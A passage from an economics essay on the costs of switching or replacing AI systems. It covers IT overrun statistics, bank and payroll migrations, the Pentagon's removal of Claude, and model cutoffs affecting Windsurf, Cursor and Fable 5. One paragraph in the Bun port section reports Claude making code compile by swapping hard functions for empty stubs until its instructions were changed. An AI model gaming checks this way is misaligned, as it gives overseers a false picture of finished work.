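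Both companies kept using AI, and neither case shows that it can't do customer service. Two well-known cases also aren't enough to estimate how often firms rehire, because companies whose cuts worked have less reason to discuss them, and companies that quietly hired contractors may not call it a reversal.

### Losing a skill without losing the staff

A firm that keeps its experts may still find that they have become worse at working without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this in a study of colonoscopy published in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

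The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the decline.

The drop in detection may have causes other than lost skill. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, and hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had without it before. A loss of skill could explain that too, if the doctors had become less attentive in general, but so could workload or a change in patients. The study is a reason to test for skill loss, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.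 Three months is also too short to tell whether the doctors would recover with practice.

An experiment published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gives stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practised mathematics with different kinds of help. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, then 17% worse in an exam where nobody had AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. Schoolchildren differ from trainee claims handlers, but the result suggests that a firm which keeps hiring juniors may still fail to produce experts if the juniors use the AI system instead of thinking problems through themselves.

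Changing models would not solve either problem. A doctor who looks less carefully because software is also checking will do the same with another company's software.

### When staying is rational and when it is a fallacy

A firm that stays with AI because it has reorganized may be reasoning well or badly. Suppose the insurer spent $1.5 million on its reorganization, and a new rule then requires a person to explain every refused claim. Over the next three years, the AI system would bring in $3 million after running costs. Human work would bring in $3.6 million, but going back to it would cost $1 million in recruitment, training and new procedures, leaving $2.6 million. This is less than the AI system would bring in, so the insurer should stay with AI.

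If the insurer had never reorganized, it would have no such exit cost and should choose human work. Its past decision matters only because leaving would now cost $1 million. The comparison leaves out the $1.5 million because the insurer has already spent it, whichever option it chooses.

Now suppose enough former handlers are willing to return that the exit cost falls to $400,000. Human work is then worth $3.2 million, and the insurer should switch. A manager who refuses because the $1.5 million "would be wasted" commits the sunk-cost fallacy, which here costs $200,000. With everything else the same, the decision shouldn't depend on whether the reorganization cost nothing or $15 million, so a manager can catch the error by asking whether either figure would change the decision.

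The J-curve makes the sunk cost fallacy harder to recognize, because patience with a disappointing project is sometimes right. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the measured benefits of computers roughly equalled their costs over one year but were two to eight times larger over longer periods. A manager can therefore defend almost any failing project by saying it is at the bottom of the curve. Managers can guard against this by writing down in advance what results would justify stopping, and when.

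Waiting may also raise the exit cost from $400,000 back to $1 million, because the former handlers who would return this year will have taken other jobs by next year. That higher cost could then be a good reason to stay, even if the manager's reason for staying this year was a bad one.

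## Large software migrations as a benchmark for replacement cost

The case for the insurer going back to human work depended on whether switching would cost $400,000 or $1 million. A real manager would have to guess that figure in advance. Few organizations have replaced a large AI system so far (the Pentagon's replacement of Claude is one case), but thousands have replaced payroll, banking and accounting software, and researchers have compared the costs of those projects with their budgets.

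### Forecasting from similar projects

People usually estimate a project's cost by listing its tasks, pricing each one and adding up the total. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that this "inside view" tends to produce optimistic estimates, because people concentrate on their own plan and ignore how similar plans turned out.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum. The team's members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the others had needed seven to ten years, and he saw no reason to think that this team was better. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

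Reference-class forecasting starts by asking how similar projects turned out, a question that Kahneman's team asked late. The forecaster chooses a class of similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their results, and only then places the new project in it. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

Older IT projects are at least a starting point for forecasting the cost of replacing an AI system, though one objection is that AI systems are too new to have a reference class. Flyvbjerg accepts that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that past projects can't predict an outcome worse than any precedent. But planners also tend to see their projects as more unusual than they are, which *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) links to poor forecasts. A company can adjust the forecast wherever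 it has evidence that AI is different.

### How IT costs are distributed

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared budgets with final costs for 1,471 IT projects, which cost $167 million on average. The mean overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. Those projects add about 33 percentage points to the mean (200% ÷ 6), so the other five sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average. Adding 27% to the budget would therefore give most projects more than they need, but would be far too little for the one in six with large overruns.

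A later study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, of which 4,677 had usable cost comparisons. The median project cost about as much as budgeted, but the mean was 1.8 times the budget. In the most extreme case, a small workflow change budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

Of the 4,677 projects, 495 (10.6%) cost more than twice their budget. Above that point the costs follow a power law, in which the share of projects that cost more than x times their budget is roughly

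10.6% × (x ÷ 2)^−1.3.

(The study puts 26.5% of its observations in this tail, which must refer to a smaller group of projects. Under the power law, a tail that large would push the mean above 2 by itself.)

According to this formula, a project that has reached twice its budget has a 41% chance of reaching four times its budget, and one that has reached four times has the same chance of reaching eight. If costs followed a bell curve, each further doubling would be much less likely than the one before.

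The mean of such a distribution depends heavily on a few enormous failures, which most organizations have not yet experienced. Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculate that the largest overrun in a group grows in proportion to the number of projects raised to the power 0.77. A group ten times as large should therefore have a worst case about six times as bad, so a company that judges by its own last ten projects will usually underestimate the risk. *Double Whammy* (2013) cites research in which high uncertainty led managers to treat a risk as less important, which would make this underestimate worse.

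The tail may be even fatter than the exponent of 1.3 in the formula above implies. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project, covering 11,011 projects according to Percival, and found that only IT had a tail exponent of 1 or less. At that level the mean is infinite, so the sample average tends to keep rising as researchers add projects.

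The 2022 study suggests that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part spreads. Its simulation of 300 connected components produced a power law. However, the simulation let the first component overrun by up to 280 times its cost and passed the same overrun on to every component connected to it, which makes huge totals easy to reach. It shows that interdependence could explain extreme overruns, but not that it does so in real projects.

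### How far to trust the figures

Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 367 firms for the 2022 study, but only 29 supplied data, and those firms kept good records. The study also left out abandoned projects. Both gaps probably make IT projects look safer than they are. The data end in 2014, although the size of overruns had not changed noticeably over the 13 years they cover.

Other surveys give very different numbers. The Standish Group's widely quoted 1994 figure was an average overrun of 189%. *How large are software cost overruns?* (Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold, 2006) compared that figure with other surveys and questioned its validity. *How to identify risky IT projects* (Jørgensen) describes a typical distribution in which 30% of software projects at least double their budget, almost three times the share in the 2022 data. Jørgensen also finds a thick tail, with the largest 10% of overruns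 making up half of the total. Researchers therefore agree more about the shape of the distribution than about how many projects are in its tail.

The causes of overruns are also disputed. TransportXtra (2018) reports that the researcher Peter Love accused Flyvbjerg of having "fooled many people" into blaming transport overruns on delusion or deception. Flyvbjerg replied that research shows reference-class forecasting works. The method needs only a sound record of results, so it can work even if the explanation of causes is wrong. The low participation rate is the more serious worry for the IT data, because a badly chosen sample would make the forecasts unreliable.

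Project costs can also leave out the worst damage. In 2003 the clothing company Levi Strauss began moving its incompatible national systems to a single SAP system, with a budget of less than $5 million. During the switch it couldn't fill orders and had to close its three US distribution centres for a week. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that the company took a $192.5 million charge against earnings in 2008.

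### Three failed migrations and one success

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, used to run on systems it rented from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and decided to move it to a version of its own platform. Lloyds contributed £450 million to the move. TSB moved most of its customers over a single weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform didn't work properly, and many customers couldn't use their accounts.

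The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, concluded in 2019 that neither the platform nor the Sabadell subsidiary that ran it had been ready. The subsidiary had tested only one of its two data centres, and differences in their configuration caused some of the problems. The failure cost TSB about £330 million in 2018, and some 80,000 customers left. Regulators fined it another £48.65 million in 2022.

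Birmingham City Council replaced its SAP finance and personnel system with Oracle's in April 2022. The project's original budget was about £19 million, and later estimates of the total cost exceeded £100 million. The council had planned to adopt Oracle's standard processes but altered the software to suit its old ones. One alteration, a custom component for matching bank payments to the accounts, didn't work, and the council struggled to produce reliable accounts. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, criticized the project's management and the decision to go live. The council eventually decided to reinstall the system with Oracle's standard processes.

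Organizations that buy standard software still risk an extreme overrun. *Overspend?* (2013), on public-sector IT projects, puts the risk at 26% for standard software and 18% for software written to order. Buyers who expect an easy installation may be less prepared to adapt the product to their organization.

Canada's government launched the Phoenix pay system in 2016 to pay about 290,000 federal employees. In 2012 the contractor, IBM, had estimated that building it would cost C$274 million, but the government approved only C$155 million. Managers stayed within the budget by removing or postponing more than 100 of 984 planned functions, shortening the schedule and cancelling a pilot. The government had also cut about 1,200 pay adviser jobs, so too few experienced people remained to correct the system's errors.

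By 2017 more than 150,000 employees were waiting for the government to fix their pay. In 2018 the Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. A Senate committee reported that unplanned costs could reach C$2.2 billion by 2023, about seven times the C$310 million planned for the whole pay reform.

Emirates Bank did much better in harder circumstances. It was replacing parts of its core banking system when it announced a merger in 2007 that doubled the size of the project. Like TSB, it then moved branches, cash machines, online banking and call centres to the new system all at once. It finished in November 2009, 7% behind schedule and 18% over the original estimate. Flyvbjerg and Budzier partly credit the bank's decisions to divide the work into modules, refuse changes to its scope and measure every activity against readiness to go live. Their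 account is a short success story rather than an independent audit, but it fits Slaughter and May's finding that TSB was not ready to go live.

### Putting off an announced exit

Companies often delay a migration even when they know it is coming. In 2015 the German software company SAP launched S/4HANA, the successor to its main business system, and planned to stop supporting the old system in 2025. In 2020 it moved the date to the end of 2027 and offered paid support until 2030. The research firm Gartner estimated that by the end of 2024 only 39% of about 35,000 customers had bought licences for S/4HANA.

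Part of this delay is sensible. The old system still worked, and customers who had waited until 2020 got two more years without paying extra. But a company that waits until the deadline may have to hire consultants at the same time as thousands of others, and it has less time to test.

A company can keep running an old SAP system after support ends, at its own risk. Customers of hosted AI models have less freedom to delay a migration. If a supplier switches off a model on its servers, customers can't keep using it there, whether or not a replacement is ready.

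### Where AI systems differ

The data connections, tools and permissions in an AI system are mostly ordinary software, so the comparison with older software suits them better than it suits some other layers. An insurer that changes its whole agent platform has to connect the new one to old records and rules, as Birmingham did, and there is little reason to expect that work to be less risky.

Replacing the model itself should usually be easier. Staff can go on making requests in plain language, and the new model can at least read the old one's instructions. The model also holds no accounts or records to move, whereas TSB had to make sure that every balance was right on Monday morning. The insurer can send the same claims to both models and compare the drafts before any customer sees them. It can then give the new model 5% of the work, and go back to the old one if something goes wrong. Most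 companies in VentureBeat's survey still needed weeks of engineering to change models, but that is short for this reference class. *Overspend?* estimates that every extra year adds 4.2 percentage points to a project's average cost risk.

Reproducing the old system's behaviour is likely to be harder. Collective agreements set each government employee's pay, so an employee could show that Phoenix had made a mistake. But no document specifies what the insurer's model does with a blurred photograph of a damp ceiling. If the new model refuses 3% more claims than the old one, the insurer has to study individual cases to find out which model was right.

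Undocumented decisions add to this problem. Suppose the old model has spent three years paying small claims that arrived just after the deadline. Customers and staff now treat this as the insurer's policy, although no manager ever chose it. The team replacing the model has to notice the practice and decide whether to keep it. Engineers can usually find forgotten rules in older software by reading the code, but they can't read a model's weights this way, and the handlers who might have remembered the reasons may have left.

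The number of connections also matters because a new model's errors compound across the steps of a workflow, much as overruns spread in the 2022 simulation. Running the two models side by side should make a typical AI replacement cheaper than a typical bank migration. But it won't reliably reveal rare cases nobody thought to test, so a company shouldn't assume AI has removed the fat tail.

### A port of half a million lines in 11 days

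AI may also make migrations cheaper. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

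Bun puts the cost of the migration at about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. He says he would never have started the project if it had required that.

The test suite made much of this possible. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could check Bun whether it was written in Zig or Rust. They made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems, and Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed, with none skipped or deleted. The tests also gave Claude a precise list of work. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

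Separate copies of Claude reviewed each change, and Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days. At one stage Claude got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. Despite these checks, users or developers later found 19 regressions (things that had stopped working), which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. An insurer that gives an old prompt to a new model faces the same kind of error.

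Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result, and the comparison with three engineers is his own estimate. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that the port works. He found 563 Rust file names inside Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, which is consistent with the company's statement that Claude Code runs on the new version of Bun. Willison also quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages are becoming less of a source of lock-in.

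This is a reasonable conclusion for software with a test suite like Bun's, but very few AI systems have one. The insurer's 2,000 old claims cover a tiny part of what its system may encounter, and experienced handlers may disagree about some of the answers. Faster programming also wouldn't have stopped TSB from going live too early or Canada from losing its pay advisers.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a common rule of thumb that 60 to 80% of software's lifetime cost comes after initial development. If development accounts for 30% and AI makes it 90% cheaper, lifetime cost falls by only 27%. The rule rests on work published between 1980 and 2002, and AI may also reduce maintenance costs, so the saving could be larger.

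Using AI to escape one dependence can create another. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when Gergely first asked Sumner about the port, US export controls had made the model that did the work unavailable. A company that plans a cheap migration around a particular model should also know what the work would cost without it.

### Pricing a $2 million replacement

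Suppose a company budgets $2 million to replace an AI system, including the model, agent platform, data connections and procedures. If the 2022 distribution applies, about half of such projects would cost $2 million or less, 39% would cost between $2 million and $4 million, and 11% would cost more than $4 million. The mean cost would be $3.6 million, or 1.8 times the budget.

A company that wants to be fairly sure of having enough money needs a reserve well above the mean. The table shows the total it would need, first under the 2022 figures and then under two assumptions that are more pessimistic. One is a tail exponent of 1, from the upper end of the 2026 result. The other is Jørgensen's estimate that 30% of projects at least double their budget.

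| Chance that the money is enough | 2022 figures | Tail exponent of 1 | 30% at least double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4.2 million | $4.2 million | $9.3 million |
| 95% | $7.1 million | $8.5 million | $16 million |
| 99% | $25 million | $42 million | $55 million |

The exponent hardly affects the 90% figure, which depends mainly on how many projects double their budget. No company would set aside $25 million for a $2 million project, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest testing whether a company could survive a 400% overrun on its largest project. For the $2 million project, that means a total cost of $10 million, which has about a 3% chance under the 2022 figures.

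The cost distribution can also change whether the company should replace the system. If the new system would bring in an extra $3 million, the project earns $1 million at its budgeted cost but loses $0.6 million at the mean cost. The company could cut its expected spending from $3.6 million to about $2.2 million by deciding in advance to stop if spending reaches $4 million, since projects that stay below that limit cost just under $2 million on average. It would then have an 89% chance of getting the $3 million benefit, worth about $2.7 million on average, so the project would have an expected gain of about $0.5 million.

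This calculation assumes that the company can recognize the overrun in time and go back to the old system at no extra cost. With a hosted model, it would need the supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has been shown to work. If the supplier retires the old model halfway through the migration, the company can't go back and may have to keep paying beyond $4 million.

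## What happened when organizations had to give up a model

The company with the $2 million budget chose to replace its system and could have stopped the project. Most evidence about switching AI models comes from companies that also chose to switch, so it understates what switching would cost everyone else. Suppose 100 companies have switching costs spread evenly between zero and $1 million, and a new model would be worth $200,000 to each. Only the 20 or so with costs below $200,000 will switch. A researcher who surveys those 20 will find an average cost of $100,000, although the average for all 100 companies is $500,000.

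When a government or a supplier takes a model away, customers have to stop using it, however much that costs them. These cases are a better test of the theory, which predicts a slow and expensive exit if an organization has adapted much of its work to one model and has no good alternative. Only a few such cases exist, and the organizations involved are unusual. In the largest, the US Department of Defense had to remove Anthropic's Claude from its classified systems in 2026.

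### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Military Times, and staff soon used it to search large data sets and write software. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on those networks in early March 2026.

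Much of the investment was in Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir runs for the military. Analysts use it to organize intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage, which language models then search for possible targets. Two people told Reuters that Palantir's prompts and workflows in Maven relied on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to use another model. Developers could also lose agents they had built to sift data. A contractor complained that the department had only just got its operators comfortable with AI, so giving up the model also meant losing model-specific skills, a form of human asset specificity.

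The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. In early March, the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, apparently the first time it had done this to an American firm.

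Anthropic depended on the Pentagon much less than the Pentagon depended on Claude. This weakened the usual economic reason for mutually dependent parties to settle, which is that a break destroys value for both. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Neither side was bargaining mainly over money, either, and quasi-rents are a poor guide to what a company will give up for a principle or a government for control over its weapons.

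On 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same 180 days to remove them from their defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for critical activities with "no viable alternative". This exemption rule is close to a test of asset specificity, because a unit can keep the model only if the next best option is nearly worthless.

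### Out in 220 days

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department finished sooner, though about a month after its own deadlines. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the department declared that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

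Saunders may have been too pessimistic because he was talking about replacing a whole system. The Pentagon could keep Maven and change the model inside it, which may have left less to certify.

Michael's 90% figure also gives a rough idea of the pace. The first 90% took 195 days and the rest took at most 25, so the last tenth went about as fast as the average earlier tenth. If a few systems had been extremely hard to convert, as the fat tail in IT costs would suggest, the last tenth should have taken much longer. But Michael did not say what he was counting, and if it was users or systems, a lot of work could have remained unfinished at 90%.

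Accounts of the exit differ a good deal. The official account comes mainly from Michael and from Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar. Stan (2026) reports Sankar's television interview in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Staff, contractors and former officials, most of them anonymous, gave the other side to Reuters in March and to the BBC in early October. MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report.

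| | Michael and Sankar | Staff, contractors and former officials |
|---|---|---|
| End of use | 90% moved by 10 September | Claude still in use in the week before 5 October, including in operations against Iran |
| Maven | moved "months ago", as of September | Claude embedded in Maven |
| Effect on the work | no operational impact | in March, some searches done by hand in Excel |
| Replacements | ChatGPT better liked, Grok much faster | in March, Claude the best and Grok inconsistent |

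The two versions of the timing may both be true. The BBC's sources said the department used Claude through Maven and was using Claude until the previous week, but they did not make clear whether the last uses went through Maven. Palantir could have changed Maven's model during the summer while analysts elsewhere kept using Claude. Palantir probably did not make the change much earlier, because the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems on 8 June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

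The harm from the change is harder to judge because most of these people had an interest in the answer. Michael was defending his department's decision. Palantir sells the ability to switch models, which Sankar credits for its commercial growth. Contractors who had learned to work with Claude had reason to want it back. "No operational impact" is also a narrow claim, since an operation can go ahead as planned even if an analyst spends a day in Excel on a search that used to take an hour. None of these people gave figures for the rework and lost hours, which a fair test would need.

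The disagreement about quality may be mostly due to timing. The contractor who preferred Claude spoke in March, while Michael was describing newer versions of ChatGPT in September. The Pentagon's next best alternative improved while the Pentagon was leaving Claude, so the quasi-rent on Claude shrank. Staff who switched later probably got a better replacement than they would have in March.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because the official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, a department platform that could not build agents or read email. Much of the gap came from the software around the models.

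The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude entirely. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses. In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities, as "a separate national security moment". One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees kept using Mythos models throughout the dispute. If so, officials made an exception for the model that was hardest to replace, as the theory would predict.

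### Why the delay is a poor measure of dependence

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the long removal showed these systems are "not just plug and play". She is probably right, but the reports of rework inside Maven are better evidence than the delay, because the Pentagon had several reasons to be slow that were unrelated to software.

The United States attacked Iran one day after Hegseth's order, and commanders had good reason not to change their tools in the middle of a campaign. Many staff also expected the order to fail. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would slow its phase-out, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors were considering how to remove Claude so that they could restore it quickly.

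The courts gave them some reason to hope until late September. Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August, exactly six months after Hegseth's order, a federal judge in California ruled in its favour on the broader restrictions. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one, MeriTalk reports. The department declared the exit complete ten days later. The ruling can't fully explain the timing, because Michael had already promised to finish by the end of September.

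Civilian agencies had even less reason to hurry. President Trump had also told them to stop using Anthropic's technology, but Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports Anthropic's claim that civilian agencies' use of Claude grew about twentyfold in a year. In October, the company announced a 40% discount for government users.

Other circumstances made the exit faster than most organizations could expect. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic broke down, and Google and xAI signed contracts as well. The Pentagon had three of the world's largest AI developers competing to help it move and a cabinet secretary ordering its staff to cooperate, advantages that a mid-sized insurer would not have if it lost its model.

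The 220 days therefore reflect technical work, reluctance, a war and an unusual amount of help. Most companies in VentureBeat's survey changed a model within a month, while the Pentagon took seven months. The theory predicts a slower change for an organization with heavy certification and a single approved model, but the case can't show how much of the difference comes from asset specificity. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might have fallen behind its rivals.

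The designation also affected Anthropic's customers. A defence contractor that has built its own tools around Claude has to remove them from its Pentagon work, even if both it and Anthropic would like to continue. The appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every developer trains its models and most update them, so a contractor can't remove this risk just by switching suppliers.

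### Coding tools whose owners changed

Windsurf and Cursor are code editors that let developers choose among models from several suppliers. Each had trouble with a supplier when one of that supplier's competitors bought the editor or seemed about to buy it.

In June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for capacity at other companies that hosted the same models, let developers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered a discount on Google's Gemini. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July. Anthropic then restored access, about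 six weeks after Mohan's message.

Windsurf had little to rebuild, because its editor already worked with several models and it could still buy Claude from other hosts. By the reasoning in the first section, it depended on Anthropic as a supplier only to the extent that those hosts were worse. With a few months' notice, that difference might have been small. But Windsurf could not arrange enough capacity for all its users in five days, so the short notice did more damage than asset specificity.

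Cursor had much more time. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would end the editor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for but would supply no new models in the meantime. It explained that Musk's companies had broken its terms before, an accusation of what Williamson calls opportunism.

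The cut-off never took place. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new cut-off date. On 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The agreement also added OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

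The Cursor case therefore tests a threat rather than an exit, and the theory predicts that the threat would be fairly weak. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own accounts. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of its users' traffic. Many users found this hard to believe, and he had an obvious reason to play down the loss.

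A weak threat doesn't fully explain why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep a popular feature in a product that had cost it $60 billion. If the guesses are right, the companies settled because both had something to lose, as economists expect when two parties depend on each other. The companies cited technical progress and stronger protections, and did not disclose the financial terms.

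Quasi-rents also don't explain why these two editors were at risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly asked for a higher price, as a supplier would in ordinary hold-up. Both sell their own coding tools, and the research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that withdrawing models had become a way to compete. A customer that pays on time and costs little to serve may still lose its model because of who acquires the customer.

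### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed reports of a way around the model's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says access returned on 1 July.

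Customers had no notice, but the theory still predicts a small loss for most of them. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, as devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports, so few organizations had time to adapt their prompts, tests or staff habits to it. Anthropic's other models still worked, and many customers probably still had their old prompts for them. The same order a year after release would have cost customers much more.

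The hardest decision for customers was whether to wait. Vercel told its users that it did not know "if or when" access would return. Suppose the insurer from earlier sections had moved to Fable 5 and lost $2,000 a day by falling back on an older Claude model. A proper move to another supplier's model would cost its usual $155,000, so waiting would be cheaper if the suspension lasted less than 78 days. The suspension lasted 18 days, so waiting would have cost about $36,000. But on the first day the insurer could not have known whether the dispute would last two weeks or a year, and if the insurer did end up having to move, each week of waiting would have delayed the move.

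Waiting would have worked in all three shorter cases, since Windsurf, Cursor and Fable 5's customers all kept or recovered their access. That partly justifies the choice of some Pentagon staff to delay, even though their own bet on a settlement failed. But waiting causes little disruption only if something else can do the work in the meantime. Windsurf's users had other models in the same editor, and Fable 5's users had older versions of Claude. The Pentagon had no second model on its classified networks when Hegseth gave his order, and some of its staff went back to Excel.

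## Owning or self-hosting the model

Windsurf lost most of its Claude capacity within five days because Anthropic controlled who could use the model. If Windsurf had been running a model on its own computers, no model supplier could have cut it off. Economists' classic remedy for hold-up is to own the asset. Open-weight models let ordinary companies adopt a version of that remedy, but for most of them self-hosting costs more than the hold-up it prevents.

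### Who decides when the contract says nothing

Williamson argued that a common boss can settle matters that two separate firms would haggle over. Steven Tadelis and Williamson give the example of Boeing, whose 787 Dreamliner fell behind schedule because outside suppliers were preoccupied with their own problems. Boeing eased the problem in 2009 by buying the company that made the fuselage.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, found a gap in this argument. An owner who sells her supply firm and becomes an employee of the buyer is as self-interested as before, so she has no obvious reason to behave better. They answered that the sale transfers the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide how an asset is used when the contract doesn't specify it. For example, if a publisher has ordered one print run and wants a second that the contract doesn't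 cover, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) returns to the power plant beside a coal mine. Ten years into a long contract, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract does not specify it. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant owned the mine, it could order the cleaner coal and replace a manager who refused. It would also be more willing to build beside the mine in the first place, because it would not have the fear of hold-up that made the bank invest too little.

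*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) uses the example of a yacht to show who should own an asset. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree, and an equal split gives him 240 ÷ 3 = 80. That is less than the 100 he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper, and the chef gets 240 ÷ 2 = 120. The chef would also get 120 if he owned the yacht himself. But if the skipper can make a similar investment, the customer should own the yacht, because the chef and the skipper both need him. In general, ownership should go to whoever makes the most important investment or is hardest to replace.

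This reasoning usually favours the developer owning the AI model, because its spending on training improves the model for thousands of customers, while an insurer's prompts help only the insurer. It also implies that the insurer should own its prompts, tests and claims data. Companies seem to divide ownership in much this way. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports a survey of 1,048 people who build with AI. Of the eight layers it covered, companies most often paid an outside provider to run the model, while 61% of respondents built their own prompt management. Cost may explain this division as well as control does.

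A model also differs from a coal mine because two owners can each have a complete copy. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the insurer gains control of its own copy while the developer keeps control of the original. But the developer loses some power to charge for access, which may reduce what it spends on the next model.

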